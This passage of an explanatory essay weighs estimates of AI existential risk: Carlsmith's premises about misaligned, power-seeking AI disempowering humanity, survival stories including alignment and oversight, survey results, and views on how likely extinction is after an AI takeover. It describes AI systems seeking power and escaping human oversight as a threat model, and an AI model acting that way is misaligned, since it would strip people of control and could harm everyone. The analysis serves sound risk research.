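4. If so, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

The fifth premise is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI system capable of something only if it would succeed when it tried. Most of the doubt about whether people could fight back is therefore doubt about the first premise.

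Because the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all five premises being true. A reader who gave each of the first four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, and accepted the fifth as certain would have to think permanent disempowerment at least about 41% likely.

The probability could be higher because humanity might be disempowered even if a premise were false. In gradual disempowerment, for example, every AI system might do what its designers intended, so the third premise would be false but the conclusion would still be true. A sceptic who multiplies the premises' probabilities and gets 5% therefore hasn't shown that humanity is 95% likely to keep its power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't quite fit his premises, and he leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking.

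The lower bound can also be wrong if the judgements behind it are wrong. If the evidence supports 30% for a premise and a reader gives it 80%, the reader's lower bound may be well above the true probability.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with a shorter argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity could survive, which means asking how either premise could be false. They describe four main ways:

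- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy people.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy them.

Cappelen and colleagues see difficulties with all four. Money and talent keep improving AI. A ban would need the agreement of countries that are racing one another. AI systems and people are likely to compete for resources and control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly over the few thousand years they consider, since even a 0.1% chance of destruction each year would amount to a 63% chance over a thousand years.

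They compare humanity's position to tossing up to four coins, one at a time. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. With fair coins, the chance of destruction is one in sixteen, or 6.25%. They also try biased coins. Each figure below is the chance that a survival story works if the ones to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
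|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although the pessimist considers each survival story only nine times as likely to fail. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the 6,561 figure to the chance of survival, but the strong optimist's estimate of that is only about three times the pessimist's.

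They conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, and that anyone who disagrees must be very confident about something. For example, someone might think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will save humanity. To put the risk below 5%, that person must also think that alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time if both plateaus failed.

This is a useful test for optimists, but it doesn't show that their confidence is misplaced. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can limit what AI is allowed to do might well give oversight more than a 75% chance of working. The failures in the table may also be connected. If a ban fails because countries are racing, the same race may lead them to neglect alignment and oversight. A moderate optimist who for this reason lowered the chance of success for each of those two from 50% to 25% would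 put the risk at 14% instead of 6.25%.

"Destroyed" here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The comfortable world therefore counts as survival, although step 4 is true in it and step 5 may be. The 6.25% isn't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because he counts lasting disempowerment as a catastrophe and his estimate runs only to 2070.

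### Too many steps or too few

Yudkowsky has objected to arguments that split an event into many stages and multiply their probabilities, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call anything more than 80% or 90% likely, so each extra stage lowers the result. Two stages at 80% give 64%, but ten stages at 80% give 11%, even if both describe the same event.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. That would mean the tests, the laws and the companies' own caution had all failed, so you ought to be more worried about the next stage than you are today. Someone who forgets this will judge the next stage by today's conditions and put its probability too low.

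Carlsmith accepts that both biases are possible and tried to check for them by cutting his argument to three premises. He gave these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept his figures consistent. The estimates based on survival stories also depend on how many stories are counted, since adding a fifth with a 50% chance of success would cut the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%.

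The opposite mistake is to judge a story as a whole and overlook how many events it requires. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and relations were then to break off. The invasion made the story easier to picture, and the second group gave the higher probability, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break in relations alone.

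The argument from a lost "superpower" to extinction could mislead people in the same way. It depends on six claims, but it makes a short, memorable story, and a listener who finds the story natural may not examine every claim. Carlsmith argues more generally that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on.

Both objections are about habits of judgement, so neither gives a reason to think the true probability is high or low. A person can estimate the probability of the whole sequence and of each step separately. If the estimate for the whole is far from what the steps imply together, they can look for a step that seems much less likely on its own than it did as part of the story.

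### Surveys that join extinction and disempowerment

The question researchers have reused most is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This covers both extinction and humanity surviving without power, so the answers can't be used to judge the likelihood of step 4 and step 6 separately.

The most recent estimates come from language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November, reports that 241 models from 33 developers gave an estimate of about 10%. The models learned from human writing, which includes much argument about this question, so the result probably reflects human opinion more than it adds to the evidence.

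An audience at a public event at Harvard was far more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event. People had chosen to attend, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number. The question also included "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led them to imagine AI development that nobody tries to slow or steer.

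In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Most people in that field joined it because they already thought the danger was serious. The respondents' comments show that they interpreted the question differently. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not make the future bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived.

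The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, 1,321 of whom answered this question. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Only 15% of the people invited took part, though Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, its organisers ran another in 2024, and in October 2025 the page still listed the results as coming soon.

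Answers in the 2023 survey also varied with the wording of the question. A different, randomly chosen group judged how likely it was that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice the other group's. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so its probability should be no higher. As with the invasion of Poland, naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. A third group, asked only about the next 100 years, gave a median of 5%, so adding a deadline made little difference.

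Forecasts of AI progress have a similar problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether they were asked about automating all labour or about machines that can do most human jobs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field adds that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on society, so the median of 5% among these experts is worth considering but shouldn't be given much weight.

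### Surveys that count deaths

Other studies cover deaths, which are easier to define than disempowerment. The largest recent one, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, reports forecasts collected in May and June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). The institute asked them about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, not about extinction.

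| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, leaving AI a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' median answers. They expected faster progress to make such a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2100, mainly because society would have less time to adapt. The 10% figure is not a forecast of extinction, since a catastrophe that killed 20% of people would leave more than 6 billion alive.

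Experts give much higher probabilities to less severe harms. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, participants gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years if business continued as usual. The examples of such outcomes were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Neither result supports step 6, although a newspaper could truthfully report either as experts expecting an AI catastrophe.

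An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In March 2026, the site put the chance of human extinction or something close to it by 2100 at 5% from all causes, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on such risks from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Individual answers varied much more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37% after excluding the few participants who answered zero.

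The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk, to find out why. The worried experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups were proportionally closer on whether more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics. The worried group evidently expected that many disasters of this size would leave enough survivors for humanity to recover.

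Ordinary people's answers may depend even more on how the question is asked. In 2023, Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two versions of a question. The much lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of other rare events. Someone with no feel for the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million may write 5% to mean "unlikely but possible".

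### From lost control to extinction

None of these surveys asked how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control. Dividing one survey's answer by another's wouldn't give that probability, because different people answered each survey and had different outcomes in mind.

In Redwood Research's notes on deaths after an AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people alive would die, on average across the possibilities, and literal extinction within 300 years would be about 25% likely. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment but gives no figure. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

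Carlsmith's chain ends before this step, so his estimate can be multiplied by Greenblatt's. Carlsmith's first five premises together come to 5.4%. With Greenblatt's 25%, the chance of extinction through those premises would be about 1.4%. If extinction were certain after disempowerment, it would be 5.4%. Quoting Carlsmith's 5% as his estimate of everyone dying therefore assumes that disempowerment almost certainly leads to extinction.

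Published summaries sometimes treat estimates of existential catastrophe as estimates of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Ord's estimate as a one-in-six chance of human extinction, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. But Ord's figures cover about the next century and are for existential catastrophe, which people might survive.

### One person's number

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He was agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest at the race to build superintelligence. Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explains that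 the figure is his own view, not the company's, and that he called the risk from current models low.

Hubinger's figure is much higher than the survey estimates. The median expert in the 2026 study gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if progress were rapid. Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance that it will kill everyone, and sooner. He may know things about unreleased models that most forecasters don't. He also works among people who worry about this danger, and Carlsmith warns that his own judgement may be distorted in ways that are hard to correct because his friends and colleagues are "heavily selected" for the same concern.

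*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the probability of human extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Yann LeCun's view with a probability below 0.01%. Averaging these figures would be pointless because Williams's is conditional and Irving's has no time limit.

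Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate the way they can check a weather forecaster's. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them. Hubinger's estimate is about a single event. If people are still alive in 2036, that will be consistent with both his estimate and an estimate of 0.1%, because both treat survival as more likely than not.
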